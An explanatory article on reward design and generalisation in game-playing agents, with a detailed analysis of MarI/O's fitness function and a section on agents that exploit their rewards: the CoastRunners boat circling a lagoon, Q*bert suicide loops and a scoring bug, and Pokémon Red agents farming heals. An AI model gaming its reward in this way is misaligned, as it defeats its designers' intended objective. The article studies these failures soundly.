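# Reward design and generalisation to new levels in game-playing agents

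## Levels, rewards and the measurement of generalisation

A game-playing agent is a computer program that controls a character in a game and improves with practice. Most such agents practise on a limited number of levels. A level is one playable layout of a game, with the same rules as the game's other levels but different terrain, enemies or goals. Generalisation is the agent's ability to play well on levels it has not practised, and it is often poor. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that master ten levels of a video game but fail badly on the eleventh, which human players would handle easily.

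For years, the standard results could not show that agents generalised poorly to new levels. The most popular test beds, including a collection of Atari games, scored each agent in the same environment where it had trained, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Measuring generalisation requires a separate set of test levels and careful interpretation of the scores.

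### One game, step by step

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game, to measure generalisation, and it is simple enough to illustrate the definitions. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles between them, some moving, kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin.

At each discrete time step, the agent receives an observation, here an image of the screen, and picks an action, such as a jump or a move to the right. The game then updates and returns a reward (nearly always zero in CoinRun) and the next observation. An observation may not contain the full state of the game, in which case the agent may need some form of memory, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

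The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Many policies output a probability for every action, and the program then either samples from those probabilities or takes the likeliest action each time. One attempt at a level is an episode. In CoinRun it ends with the coin, with death, or after 1,000 steps. The return is the total reward of an episode, and training algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

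$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.999$ for CoinRun because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin collected at step 50 then keeps about 95% of its value and one collected at step 500 about 61%, so training favours speed even though the game's reward does not depend on it. Without the discount, the return is either zero or the value of the coin, so the average return is proportional to the share of levels the agent finishes.

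The reward function is the formula that produces the reward at each step. The designer writes it with an intended objective in mind, such as having the character finish the level, but the formula may not capture that objective. If the designer rewarded the agent for every move to the right instead of for getting the coin, the agent would have a proxy reward, which measures something correlated with the intended objective.

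### Two ways to train a policy

Neuroevolution evolves a population of networks. *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) describes the basic cycle. Each network plays for a certain time, a fitness function scores the whole run with a single number, and networks with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Offspring come from mutation, a small random change to a parent, or from crossover, a mixture of two parents. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. Because the algorithm needs only one number per network, and no record of which actions earned the points, it can optimise almost any score that a designer can compute, including a badly chosen one.

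*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves a network's wiring along with its connection weights. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs. Mutations then change weights, add a connection, or split an existing connection with a new node. In a split, the first half gets weight 1 and the second half keeps the old weight, so behaviour changes little at first. Each new connection receives an innovation number from a global counter, and descendants inherit it. When two networks mate, the algorithm matches connections by number, takes each matched connection from either parent at random, and takes the unmatched ones from the fitter parent. New structure usually lowers fitness until evolution has tuned its weights, so NEAT protects it by grouping networks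 into species, using a distance that grows with the number of unmatched connections and the weight differences among matched ones. NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the size of its species, which keeps competition mostly within species and stops any one species from taking over the population (150 networks in most of the original experiments). MarI/O, a program that learned to play *Super Mario World*, used NEAT.

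Reinforcement learning uses rewards as they arrive at each step. It adjusts a network's weights using gradients, computing which small change to each weight would improve the result. Two algorithms are common in the literature on games.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between playing a batch of steps and running several rounds of gradient updates on that batch. The updates make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. Large updates on one batch can destroy a working policy, so PPO's objective removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its old value.

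Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing optimally afterwards. After every step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent plays by choosing the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) extended the method to screen images by using a neural network to produce the estimates and training it on random samples of stored play.

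A fitness function can be the sum of the step-by-step rewards used in reinforcement learning, so evolution and reinforcement learning may well optimise the same quantity. In both, the intended objective influences training only through the number the designer chose to compute.

### Levels as draws from a distribution

Procedural generation uses an algorithm to create levels from a random seed. In CoinRun, the seed completely determines the level, and $2^{32}$ seeds provide a practically unlimited supply of levels. Goldie, Wang and colleagues credit the technique with training agents that can handle a distribution of levels instead of solving particular ones (*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, 2026).

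Kirk and colleagues turn this into a formal definition. Write $c$ for the seed, which stays the same throughout an episode, and $p$ for the distribution that seeds come from. Let $R(\pi, c)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$. An agent that practises on $N$ levels $c_1, \dots, c_N$ maximises

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i),$$

whereas the researcher cares about

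$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[R(\pi, c)\right].$$

The generalisation gap is the difference:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

The expected gap would be zero if the policy were chosen independently of the training levels and those levels were drawn from $p$. Training breaks this independence by selecting weights that do well on those $N$ levels, including their accidents of layout, so the training average tends to overstate how well the policy does on new levels.

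Researchers cannot test an agent on every level, so they estimate $J_{\text{test}}$ on a sample of levels the agent has not seen. When the agent gets no further training on them, the result measures zero-shot transfer. A commercial game with a few dozen hand-made levels has no generator to sample from, so $p$ is an idealisation.

An invented example shows how the quantities can differ. The coin is worth 10 points, and three policies each play 5 training levels and 100 unseen ones. The first has memorised the training levels, the second has learned a rougher but more general way of playing, and the third presses buttons at random and reaches the coin in 30% of its attempts on both sets.

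| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 10.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| General | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Random | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The general policy is the best choice for new levels, although the memorising policy has the highest training return and the random policy has the smallest gap between training and test return. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap only as a supplement to test return. With 100 test levels, the test returns of the two trained policies each have a standard error of about 0.5, so the 1.5-point difference between them would be only suggestive.

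The random player turns out to matter in real measurements. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels each of eight games from Procgen, the collection to which CoinRun belongs, and ran a random player on the same levels. In a game called heist, agents reached 6.94 on the training levels after 25 million steps, where random play got 3.54. Their return on unseen levels had not moved since the 8-million-step runs, when it was statistically indistinguishable from random play. The agents had learned a good deal about 200 levels and, as far as the scores can tell, nothing about heist. (The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training length was not the only difference.)

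Keshari also found that the gap depends on how the program picks actions. In the game miner, the 8-million-step policies scored 5.93 on unseen levels when the program sampled from their probabilities, but 0.60 when it always took the most likely action. Random play scored 1.17, so the same networks on the same levels can look far better than chance or worse than it. In fruitbot, taking the most likely action scored higher than sampling, at 25.79 against 22.89, so no fixed correction can convert between the two kinds of score. The training runs were short, with six per game, and the difference should shrink for policies that give one action nearly all the probability. Still, gaps reported in different papers may not measure the same thing.

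### Specification, search and transfer

When an agent fails, the explanation may lie in any of three places, and discussions often run them together.

One question is specification, or whether the reward measures the intended objective. Suppose a designer wants the character to reach the coin but rewards distance to the right. A policy that dies at the last obstacle before the coin collects nearly the full reward. More training may not fix this, because the policy has little reward left to gain. Stanley and Miikkulainen warned of a similar problem with fitness penalties for large networks, which are common in neuroevolution. Nobody knows in advance how large the penalty should be, and the altered fitness function may lead evolution somewhere the designer of the original function did not intend.

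Even when a reward matches the objective, the training procedure may fail to find high reward. CoinRun rewards only collecting the coin, which matches the objective of reaching it, but an agent that never reaches a coin receives zero for everything it tries and has nothing to learn from. CoinRun reduces this problem because its levels vary widely in difficulty, and early successes on easy levels prepare the agent for harder ones. A deceptive reward is worse, since its steady increase leads the search away from the best solution. To distinguish a hard level from a badly played one, researchers use regret, which is the best return achievable on a level minus the agent's return on it.

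The remaining question is whether the behaviour transfers to new levels. A policy can fail there even when the reward is right and the training return is high, because it relies on something peculiar to the levels it was trained on.

Comparing an agent's returns on training and unseen levels gives a first indication of what went wrong. A low return on the training levels suggests a problem with search, while a high return on the training levels and a low one on unseen levels suggests a problem with transfer. If both returns are high but the designer is still unhappy with the play, the problem is probably the reward. Keshari's heist agents fit the transfer pattern, since their search was succeeding.

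Comparing returns on training and test levels can fail to show which goal a policy has learned. In CoinRun the coin always lies at the far right, so a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end can earn identical returns on every training and test level from the same generator. Only a level with the coin somewhere else would distinguish them. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal on such a level is called goal misgeneralisation.

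A failure does not have to be fixed where it occurs. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses poor transfer by changing the reward during training. It reports that, on simulated robots, this raised performance in unseen environments to match performance in training, whereas ordinary PPO overfitted.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

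If an agent trained with one reward on one level fails on the next, that single case is enough to show that success in training does not guarantee success on other levels. It is not enough to estimate how often such failures occur. It is also weak evidence about their causes, because nobody varied the reward, the observations or the number of levels.

A competition can show how whole systems compare when the organisers score all entries by the same rules and keep the test levels hidden, so that entrants cannot tune their agents to them. But entries differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute a win to any one difference.

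Kirk and colleagues argue, without proving it, that no general guarantee of transfer is likely to follow from defining levels only as seeds, because one can construct collections in which the training levels give no information about the rest. For example, if each level of a game hides the coin behind one of two identical doors and the seed decides which, an agent can memorise the right door for a thousand seeds and still have to guess on the next. Any theorem that guarantees transfer must therefore assume something about what levels share, and it applies to a particular game only if that assumption holds there.

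Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause. Cobbe and colleagues trained nine CoinRun agents for 256 million steps each, varying the number of training levels from 100 to an unlimited supply. They then repeated the procedure five times with newly drawn training sets. A consistent difference in test return between the agents must come from the number of levels or from something that changes with it, such as how often an agent sees each level. Experiments with other games, algorithms and networks are needed to show whether the result holds more widely.

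Inspecting a trained network could show which features of the screen a policy responds to, which cannot be determined from returns alone. In principle, a researcher could use it to tell the coin-seeking policy from the right-running one before anyone builds a level on which they behave differently. In practice, the obstacle is the same one Risi and Togelius describe for evolved networks: a person cannot easily work out what they do by looking at them. Finding a unit that becomes active whenever a coin is on the screen establishes only a correlation. To find out whether the policy depends on that unit, a researcher has to alter it and watch how the character plays.

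## A documented case: MarI/O in Super Mario World

SethBling's *MarI/O* (2015) used NEAT to evolve networks that played the platform game *Super Mario World*. It learned to finish one level, then had to start learning again on the next. SethBling, a video maker, published the whole script, so anyone can check what the networks received, how the program scored them and when it cut a run short.

### What the networks receive

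The game runs at about 60 frames per second. On every fifth frame, MarI/O reads the game's memory, turns it into 170 numbers and feeds them to the network. One of these inputs is a bias, which is always 1. The other 169 describe a 13-by-13 square of tiles centred on Mario, and each takes one of three values. The network has one output for each of eight buttons, and the program holds down the buttons with positive outputs until the next reading.

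| Input | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solid tile | Ground, pipes, blocks |
| −1 | Any sprite | Enemies, power-ups, moving platforms |
| 0 | Everything else | Air and, apparently, ordinary coins |

In this game, a sprite is an object that can move and animate freely. According to a reply to skypickle in the forum thread about the script, *layers and other variables in SMW*, the game keeps at most 12 sprites at once, plus a separate set of "extended sprites" such as hammers and fireballs. MarI/O reads the positions of both sets but not their types.

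An input of −1 can stand for something that kills Mario, strengthens him, carries him across a gap or completes the level. The sprites listed in SnesLab's *Super Mario World/Sprites* include Koopas (turtle-like enemies), mushrooms, flowers, keys, moving platforms and the goal tape that ends a level. Mario's own fireball produces the same −1 as a hammer flying towards him. The program also compares only one position per sprite with the grid, so an enemy several tiles wide usually marks a single cell.

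A network that has evolved to jump whenever a −1 comes close will jump over a Koopa, and also over a mushroom that would have let Mario survive a hit. On a single level this may do little harm, because the mushroom always comes out of the same block and the solid tiles around it can trigger a different response. On another level, the same arrangement of tiles may surround an enemy.

No input to MarI/O distinguishes coins from everything else. The game identifies each kind of tile by a two-byte number, and MarI/O reads only the high byte. It enters a 1 in the grid when that byte is 1, which happens for tile numbers from 256 to 511. Ordinary coins appear to have numbers below 256, as empty air does, so both give 0. The game also has moving coins, which are sprites and give −1.

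The script also contains two lines that would read Mario's horizontal and vertical speed, but SethBling commented them out. Speed matters because Mario jumps higher from a run than from a standstill, and the right moment to jump depends on how fast he is going. A network could in principle make up for some of the missing information with a simple memory, since its neurons keep their values from one reading to the next and mutation can connect them in loops. But it would have to evolve that memory, whereas a speed input would have been available from the first generation.

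The grid extends six tiles (96 pixels) to either side of Mario, a distance he covers in about half a second at full speed. Earlier experiments with Mario agents had tried grids of different sizes.

### What the fitness function rewards

At the end of a run, MarI/O computes

$$\text{fitness} = x_{\max} - \frac{T}{2} + B,$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the rightmost position Mario reached, in pixels, and $T$ is the number of frames the run lasted. The bonus $B$ is 1,000 if $x_{\max}$ is greater than 4,816 and zero otherwise.

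The formula has no term for coins, points, power-ups, defeated enemies or death. When Mario dies, he stops making progress, and the run ends just as it would if he were standing against a wall. Two networks that get equally far in the same time receive the same fitness, even if one walked Mario into a pit.

Engadget's *Artificial intelligence learns Mario level in just 34 attempts* incorrectly reports that fitness falls when Mario moves left. In the script, $x_{\max}$ never decreases, so the only penalty for moving left is the time it takes.

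The bonus is the script's stand-in for finishing the level, and it depends on a coordinate that SethBling hard-coded for Donut Plains 1, the level he trained on. (The script uses a different number, 3,186, for the older game *Super Mario Bros.*) A network would collect the bonus partway through a longer level and would never collect it on a level that ends before that coordinate. The game's memory has a flag for each level that records whether the player has beaten it, but the script does not use them.

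On Donut Plains 1 itself, the bonus works reasonably well. It is worth 2,000 frames of play, so a slow network that passes the mark outranks a fast one that dies just before it, unless the slow run lasts more than about 33 seconds longer. But TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted speedruns, lists both a normal and a secret exit for this level, and the formula has no term for finding the secret one.

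An example shows how the formula treats coins. Two networks both reach position 2,000 and get no further. One run lasts 1,200 frames and the other lasts 1,400, because Mario made a detour to collect coins:

$$2000 - \frac{1200}{2} = 1400, \qquad 2000 - \frac{1400}{2} = 1300.$$

After each generation, MarI/O deletes the lower-scoring half of every species. If these two networks made up a species, it would delete the coin collector. In a larger species the coin collector might survive for a while, but it would continue to rank below networks that play equally well and skip the coins. The size of the fitness difference hardly matters, because MarI/O allots offspring to each species by its members' average rank, not their raw fitness.

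Whether this is a flaw depends on what the designer wants. If the goal is only to get Mario through Donut Plains 1, distance is a good proxy and ignoring coins is sensible. If the goal is for Mario to play as a person might, picking up coins and looking for secret exits, the formula selects against some of that behaviour.

### When a run ends

Many of the 300 networks in a population make Mario walk into a wall and stay there, so the script ends runs that stop making progress. It keeps a counter that starts at 20, falls by one every frame and returns to 20 whenever Mario reaches a new rightmost point. The run ends when the counter plus a quarter of the frames played so far falls to zero.

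Let $F$ be the frame on which Mario last reached a new rightmost point and $s$ the number of frames since then. The run ends when

$$20 - s + \frac{F+s}{4} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{80+F}{3}.$$

The allowance for going without progress therefore grows during the run.

| Frame of last progress | Frames allowed without progress | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 27 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 160 | 2.7 |
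| 1,000 | 360 | 6.0 |
| 2,000 | about 693 | 11.6 |

This saves a lot of computing time early in training, when a network that does nothing uses less than half a second of play. It also rules out some correct ways of playing. Suppose Mario must wait five seconds, or 300 frames, for a moving platform. He can wait that long only if he arrives after about frame 820, nearly 14 seconds into the run. If he reaches the platform earlier, the script ends the run of any network that waits for it.

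Backtracking is harder still, because the count continues until Mario passes his old rightmost point. If he enters a dead end, he has to walk back, find the other route and pass that point within the allowance. At frame 400, the allowance lets him cover 200 pixels at walking pace, about 1.25 pixels per frame. A dead end more than about six tiles deep then ends the run, even if he turns round at once and the other route is no longer than the first. At a full run, he could escape from one more than twice as deep. Organisers of Mario competitions used levels with dead ends to test agents before MarI/O appeared. The game also has vertical levels, where Mario can climb steadily towards the exit without reaching a new rightmost point.

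The stall rule also changes the price of time in the fitness function. The run's length $T$ includes the final stretch without progress, and that stretch is longer when Mario makes his last progress later. Substituting $T = F + s$ gives

$$\text{fitness} = x_{\max} - \frac{2F}{3} - \frac{40}{3} + B.$$

Each frame before Mario last reaches a new rightmost point therefore lowers the score by two thirds of a point, not half. In the coin example, Mario last made progress at frame 880 in the 1,200-frame run and at frame 1,030 in the 1,400-frame run. The second network's detour lowered its score by 100 points but took only 150 frames, or two and a half seconds. If Mario had made no progress during those 150 frames, and they had begun before about frame 370, the script would have ended the run during the detour.

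### The training run

Before each attempt, MarI/O loads the same save state, a snapshot of the game at the start of the level. Every network therefore faces the same terrain and the same enemies in the same starting positions. Pressing the same buttons on the same frames should produce the same run.

Hackaday reported that the program took 34 generations to finish Donut Plains 1 without dying, and that the successful network had fewer than a dozen neurons, evidently not counting the inputs. With 300 networks per generation, that is about 10,000 attempts, not the 34 that Engadget reported. The true number is somewhat lower because the best network of each species carries its score into the next generation without playing again. A reader who ran the script commented on Hackaday's article that Mario first beat the level in generation 11, so the figure of 34 may reflect luck as much as the level's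 difficulty.

In the notation of the previous section, this is training with $N = 1$. Evolution selected among about 10,000 networks by their scores on one level from one starting point. A network that jumps at any gap would score the same as one that jumps at a particular arrangement of blocks in Donut Plains 1, provided both got Mario equally far in the same time.

A short post on the Kottke blog, also titled *MarI/O*, reported that the program had to learn to play all over again on each new level, as it was then doing in a live stream. The post gives no score for the trained network on a new level, so the network might have failed at the first enemy or come close to the end.

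The script's "Play Top" button loads the save state and runs the network with the highest fitness. Replacing the save state with one from another level and pressing the button would have been an easy way to measure zero-shot transfer, at least for as long as the stall rule let the run continue. Neither Hackaday nor the Kottke post reports such a test.

### Why the cause remains unclear

A network evolved on Donut Plains 1 could fail on the next level because it trained on only that one. A Hackaday reader suspected this at the time and predicted that the network would crash on any slight modification of the level. If that is the whole explanation, evolving the same kind of network with the same fitness function on many levels should improve its performance on unseen ones.

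The inputs suggest a different outcome, because a −1 can mean either an enemy or a platform. When the right action depends on which it is, a network may manage on one level by relying on the surrounding tiles. Training on many levels would make that shortcut unreliable without supplying the missing information. Performance on the training levels would then fall towards performance on unseen levels, so the generalisation gap would shrink even though the agent had not improved on new levels.

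The fitness function and the stall rule could also be responsible. On a level that requires a long wait near the start, a network evolved from scratch would fail, and so would one evolved on Donut Plains 1. This is a failure of specification and search, and would occur even if everything the network had learned carried over perfectly.

Retraining on the new level can rule out some of these explanations. If a fresh population learns to finish it, the inputs, the fitness function and the stall rule are good enough for that level alone. They may still be inadequate for a single network that has to handle both levels, since the same grid of numbers can require different buttons in each. Another Hackaday reader told the sceptic that the program was working fine on different levels, but did not say whether the networks had trained on those levels first.

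SethBling's run alone cannot show what caused the failure. The single training level, the three-valued inputs, the fitness based on distance and time, or a combination of them would account for it. Separating their effects would take at least eight versions of the program, covering every combination of one training level or many, coarse or detailed inputs, and the original fitness function or a broader one. Each version would need several training runs, since the generation in which a run first succeeds seems to vary widely. All versions would have to play the same unseen levels and be compared on a measure such as the share of levels finished, because fitness values from different formulas are not comparable.

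### Changes by later users

People who downloaded the script soon began to alter it. One complaint was that the time penalty discourages sensible caution, such as ducking in a hole while a Bullet Bill flies past. Some users replaced the distance score with a count of the different tiles Mario had encountered, which rewards exploring in any direction. One of them reported that after this change Mario got stuck at walls in Yoshi's Island 1, an early level.

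*Optimizing Mario Adventures in a Constrained Environment* (Jain, 2023) rewards both coins and distance in *Super Mario Bros.* and penalises time. With such a formula, the value of a coin determines which detours survive selection. If MarI/O had given 10 points per coin, the 150-frame detour above would have raised the score only if it collected more than ten coins.

A student paper, *Evolving Mario to Maximize Coin Score Using Neat and Novelty*, made coins the goal and hid bonus rooms full of them where coins were otherwise scarce. This made the reward deceptive, because a network that went where coins were plentiful moved away from the richest rooms. The paper therefore tried NEAT alongside novelty search, which selects networks for behaving differently from earlier ones rather than for scoring well.

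If MarI/O's fitness function had rewarded coins but its inputs had stayed the same, evolution could have found a route through Donut Plains 1 that passes many coins, but not a network that heads for coins wherever they are, because a coin and empty air produce the same inputs.

Other users added Mario's speed or the type of each sprite to the inputs. One version grew to more than 3,500 inputs and ran out of memory, and in another Mario still got stuck at walls. The change most relevant to generalisation was one user's proposal to have each network play from several save states and average the scores. The user claimed this reduced overfitting quite a bit, but gave no figures and had also added inputs and made other changes to the program.

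## Other cases of agents trained on a one-sided reward

MarI/O's fitness function measured only distance and time, which did little visible harm on the level where it trained. Agents in other games have done worse under rewards that measured only part of what their designers wanted. Some collected points in a way that defeated the purpose of the game. In *Pokémon Red*, designers patched the reward one term at a time, and new terms had new side effects. Agents also tend to ignore useful things that the reward omits.

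### Exploited rewards

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. Most people who play the game try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

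The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally. OpenAI gives no raw scores and does not say how many training runs produced this behaviour.

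An example with invented numbers shows why circling the lagoon can earn more than finishing the race. Suppose the course has 60 targets worth one point each, and each ten-second circuit of the lagoon earns three points. A boat that finishes the race earns at most 60 points. A boat that circles the lagoon reaches that total after 200 seconds and keeps scoring. A better learning algorithm would not help, because it would probably find the lagoon sooner.

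DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for the final outcome. Such rewards can change which policy is best. But OpenAI says the points came from the game's own scoring system, which presumably worked well enough for human players because they already wanted to race.

OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), which announced a research platform with more than 1,000 games, reports "numerous examples" of agents that, like the boat, farmed points instead of completing the game's mission. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the characters became trapped in endless loops that earned points quickly.

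Evolutionary algorithms also find exploits. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, which, unlike NEAT, keeps the network's wiring fixed. In each generation, the algorithm makes 798 variants of one network by adding random noise to its roughly 1.7 million weights. Each variant plays one episode, and a weighted average of the 50 highest scorers becomes the next network.

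One of the games was Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a round by changing their colours. One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life to replace the one it had just lost. The agent kept repeating this cycle. This was possible only because training episodes continued after a death, a setting that Chrabaszcz and colleagues had chosen so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives.

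Another agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second round, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The platforms began to blink, and the agent's score climbed to nearly one million before the episode's time limit. The algorithm's other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, and the best run of a competing evolution strategy averaged 12,775. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no human score.

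This agent often failed to trigger the bug when the start of the same level changed slightly. The researchers tested the same network in 30 episodes that began with different numbers of idle steps, up to 30, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The reported average of 263,242 therefore comes from about eight scores near a million and 22 far lower ones.

CoastRunners worked as built, and the mistake was to treat its score as a measure of racing. The problem in Q\*bert was a bug in the game itself, and someone who wanted only the highest possible score might call that agent a success.

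### Patched rewards

*Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy role-playing game from 1996, keeps no running score, so anyone training an agent on it has to write a reward. The player explores a large map, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains a party of up to six of them in turn-based battles. To win, the player must beat eight gym leaders and then a champion. The first gym leader is Brock. The second, Misty, is in Cerulean City, on the far side of a maze-like cave called Mt. Moon.

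The programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokemon Red and described the work in a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, he first rewarded the agent for reaching screens that looked noticeably different from earlier ones. The agent explored, but it also stood in front of water, because the animation kept producing new pixels. It ran away from every battle because fighting brought no reward.

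Whidden then added a reward for the total level of the Pokémon in the party, and the agent began to fight and catch them. But at a Pokémon Center, where players heal their party, it used a computer to deposit some of its Pokémon, which sharply reduced the party's total level and therefore the reward. From then on the agent avoided Pokémon Centers and did not heal its party, until Whidden changed the reward again.

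The level reward also encouraged the agent to make a bad purchase. One character sells Magikarp, a notoriously weak Pokémon, at a high price. Buying it adds five levels to the party at once, and the agent reportedly did so more than 10,000 times. After 50,000 hours of play, the agent could beat Brock but had never found its way through Mt. Moon.

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), including Whidden, continued this work in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded new map positions instead of new screens, which removed the incentive to watch water. They trained the agent with PPO on a reward with four terms.

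| Term | Amount | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 2 for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story | Progress through the story |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each new position | Exploration |
| Healing | 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, added up over the party | Keeping the party healthy |
| Level | 0.5 per level until the party's total reaches 22, then 0.125 | Training and catching Pokémon without endless fights |

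The smaller reward above 22 levels limits what the agent can gain from purchases like Magikarp. But the healing term gives about 2.5 for restoring one Pokémon from almost no health, which is more than the event reward for beating a gym leader and equal to the reward for 500 new positions.

Pleines and colleagues then trained versions with one reward term removed or enlarged, with five training runs each. They started the agent after the game's opening errand and normally gave it the Pokémon Squirtle, which has an advantage against Brock. Bill's quest, in the table below, is a short task that opens the way to the next city.

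| Reward | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Finished Bill's quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 99% | 85% | 27% | 11% |
| No navigation term | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Navigation term × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No healing term | 99% | 91% | 7% | 0% |
| No level term | 95% | 79% | 31% | 32% |

Without the navigation reward, the agent visited about 35 positions in an episode and barely left the starting area. With ten times the usual navigation reward, it did little except explore, avoiding even battles and menus to save steps for walking.

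The healing term led to the clearest exploit. When the agent started with another Pokémon, Bulbasaur, it learned to fight wild Zubats in Mt. Moon. Bulbasaur and Zubat both have a move that drains health from the opponent, so each kept recovering and the battle hardly ever ended. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and none reached Cerulean City. Without the healing term, 26% of the Bulbasaur episodes reached the city. When the agent started with Charmander, at least one of the five runs ended up fighting wild Pokémon near the starting town and returning to the player's mother, who heals the party.

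The level term may have been unnecessary. When Pleines and colleagues removed it, the average level of the agent's strongest Pokémon barely changed, from 27.52 to 27.45. The average party shrank from 3.5 Pokémon to 1.6, so the term seems mainly to have encouraged the agent to catch more Pokémon. Without the term, the agent completed slightly more milestones, but results varied so much between runs that this difference could be due to chance.

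Discounting introduced another bias. In a version that let the agent choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is better against Brock. Squirtle takes one more step to reach. With a discount factor of 0.997, a one-step delay reduces the value of an immediate reward by 0.3%, or 0.006 for a 2-point event. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, so its 2-point reward is worth only about 0.0002 when the agent makes its choice. The loss from one extra step is therefore about 25 times the value of the reward for beating Brock, even if the choice of Pokémon decided the battle.

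None of these agents reached the third gym, which lies behind a tree that the player has to cut down. To do so, the player must find a particular item, teach the move Cut to a suitable Pokémon and use the move through a menu, none of which the agent had needed to do before. Pleines and colleagues conclude that getting past the tree would require another reward, and warn that each refinement could create new exploits. In all thirty playthroughs by skilled human players, the players completed every milestone the researchers tracked. They took about 11,000 steps on average to reach Cerulean City, less than half as many as the standard agent.

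In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) found similar problems in the game's opening minutes. Their early agents paced between two tiles to collect small movement rewards, or kept pressing the same button. They added penalties for revisiting tiles and repeating actions, and removed two menu buttons. Large penalties made training collapse, so they used mild ones of 0.02 to 0.2. The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%.

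That result shows that the agent responded to the penalties, but not that it played better, because the researchers penalised much the same behaviour that they used to identify loops. They counted an episode as a loop if it had many visits to one tile or many repeated action patterns. With the full system, agents left the house in about 65% of episodes and won the first battle in about half, but Mudireddy and Patibandla report no success rates without the penalties for comparison.

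### Silent rewards

MarI/O ignored coins, which its fitness function did not count and its inputs could not represent. In Seaquest, another of the Atari games that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used, the player controls a submarine that has to surface for air. In most runs, the evolved agents ignored their oxygen supply. They dived to the bottom and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something, until the oxygen ran out and they died.

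In Seaquest, surfacing for air earns little or no immediate reward, but it lets the agent play longer and score more. The fitness function was the total score, so it favoured agents that surfaced, at least indirectly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe staying underwater as an easily reached local optimum, because the agents already scored far more than random play and small changes to the network did not lead to anything better. They also say that the agents could not detect the lack of oxygen. The failure to surface was therefore due to failed search, and perhaps poor perception, as much as to the lack of immediate reward.

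The *Pokémon Red* experiments isolate the effect better, because Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward and changed nothing else. With the reward, the standard agent visited Pokémon Centers about 19 times per episode. Without it, the average fell to 0.04. They repeated the comparison with other first Pokémon and with faster text and animations, and without the reward the average never rose above 0.01. Human players made about 12.5 visits.

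Pokémon Centers would have helped the agent later. When every Pokémon in the party faints, the game sends the player back to the last Pokémon Center visited, or home to the starting town if there was none. Agents without the healing reward lost their whole party about as often as the others, between nine and ten times per episode, but had to walk all the way back each time. They reached Cerulean City at least as often, and the cost appeared only afterwards, when just 7% beat Misty and none finished Bill's quest. (With five runs per version and large differences between them, the drop in visits is far more certain than the drop in victories.)

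The full reward gave the agent an indirect incentive to heal, since a healthier party wins more battles and battles earn event rewards. But those rewards may arrive hundreds or thousands of steps later, and with a discount factor of 0.997 a reward loses half its value every 231 steps. An object can therefore help increase the quantity the agent maximises and still have almost no influence on what the agent learns.

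### Collections of cases

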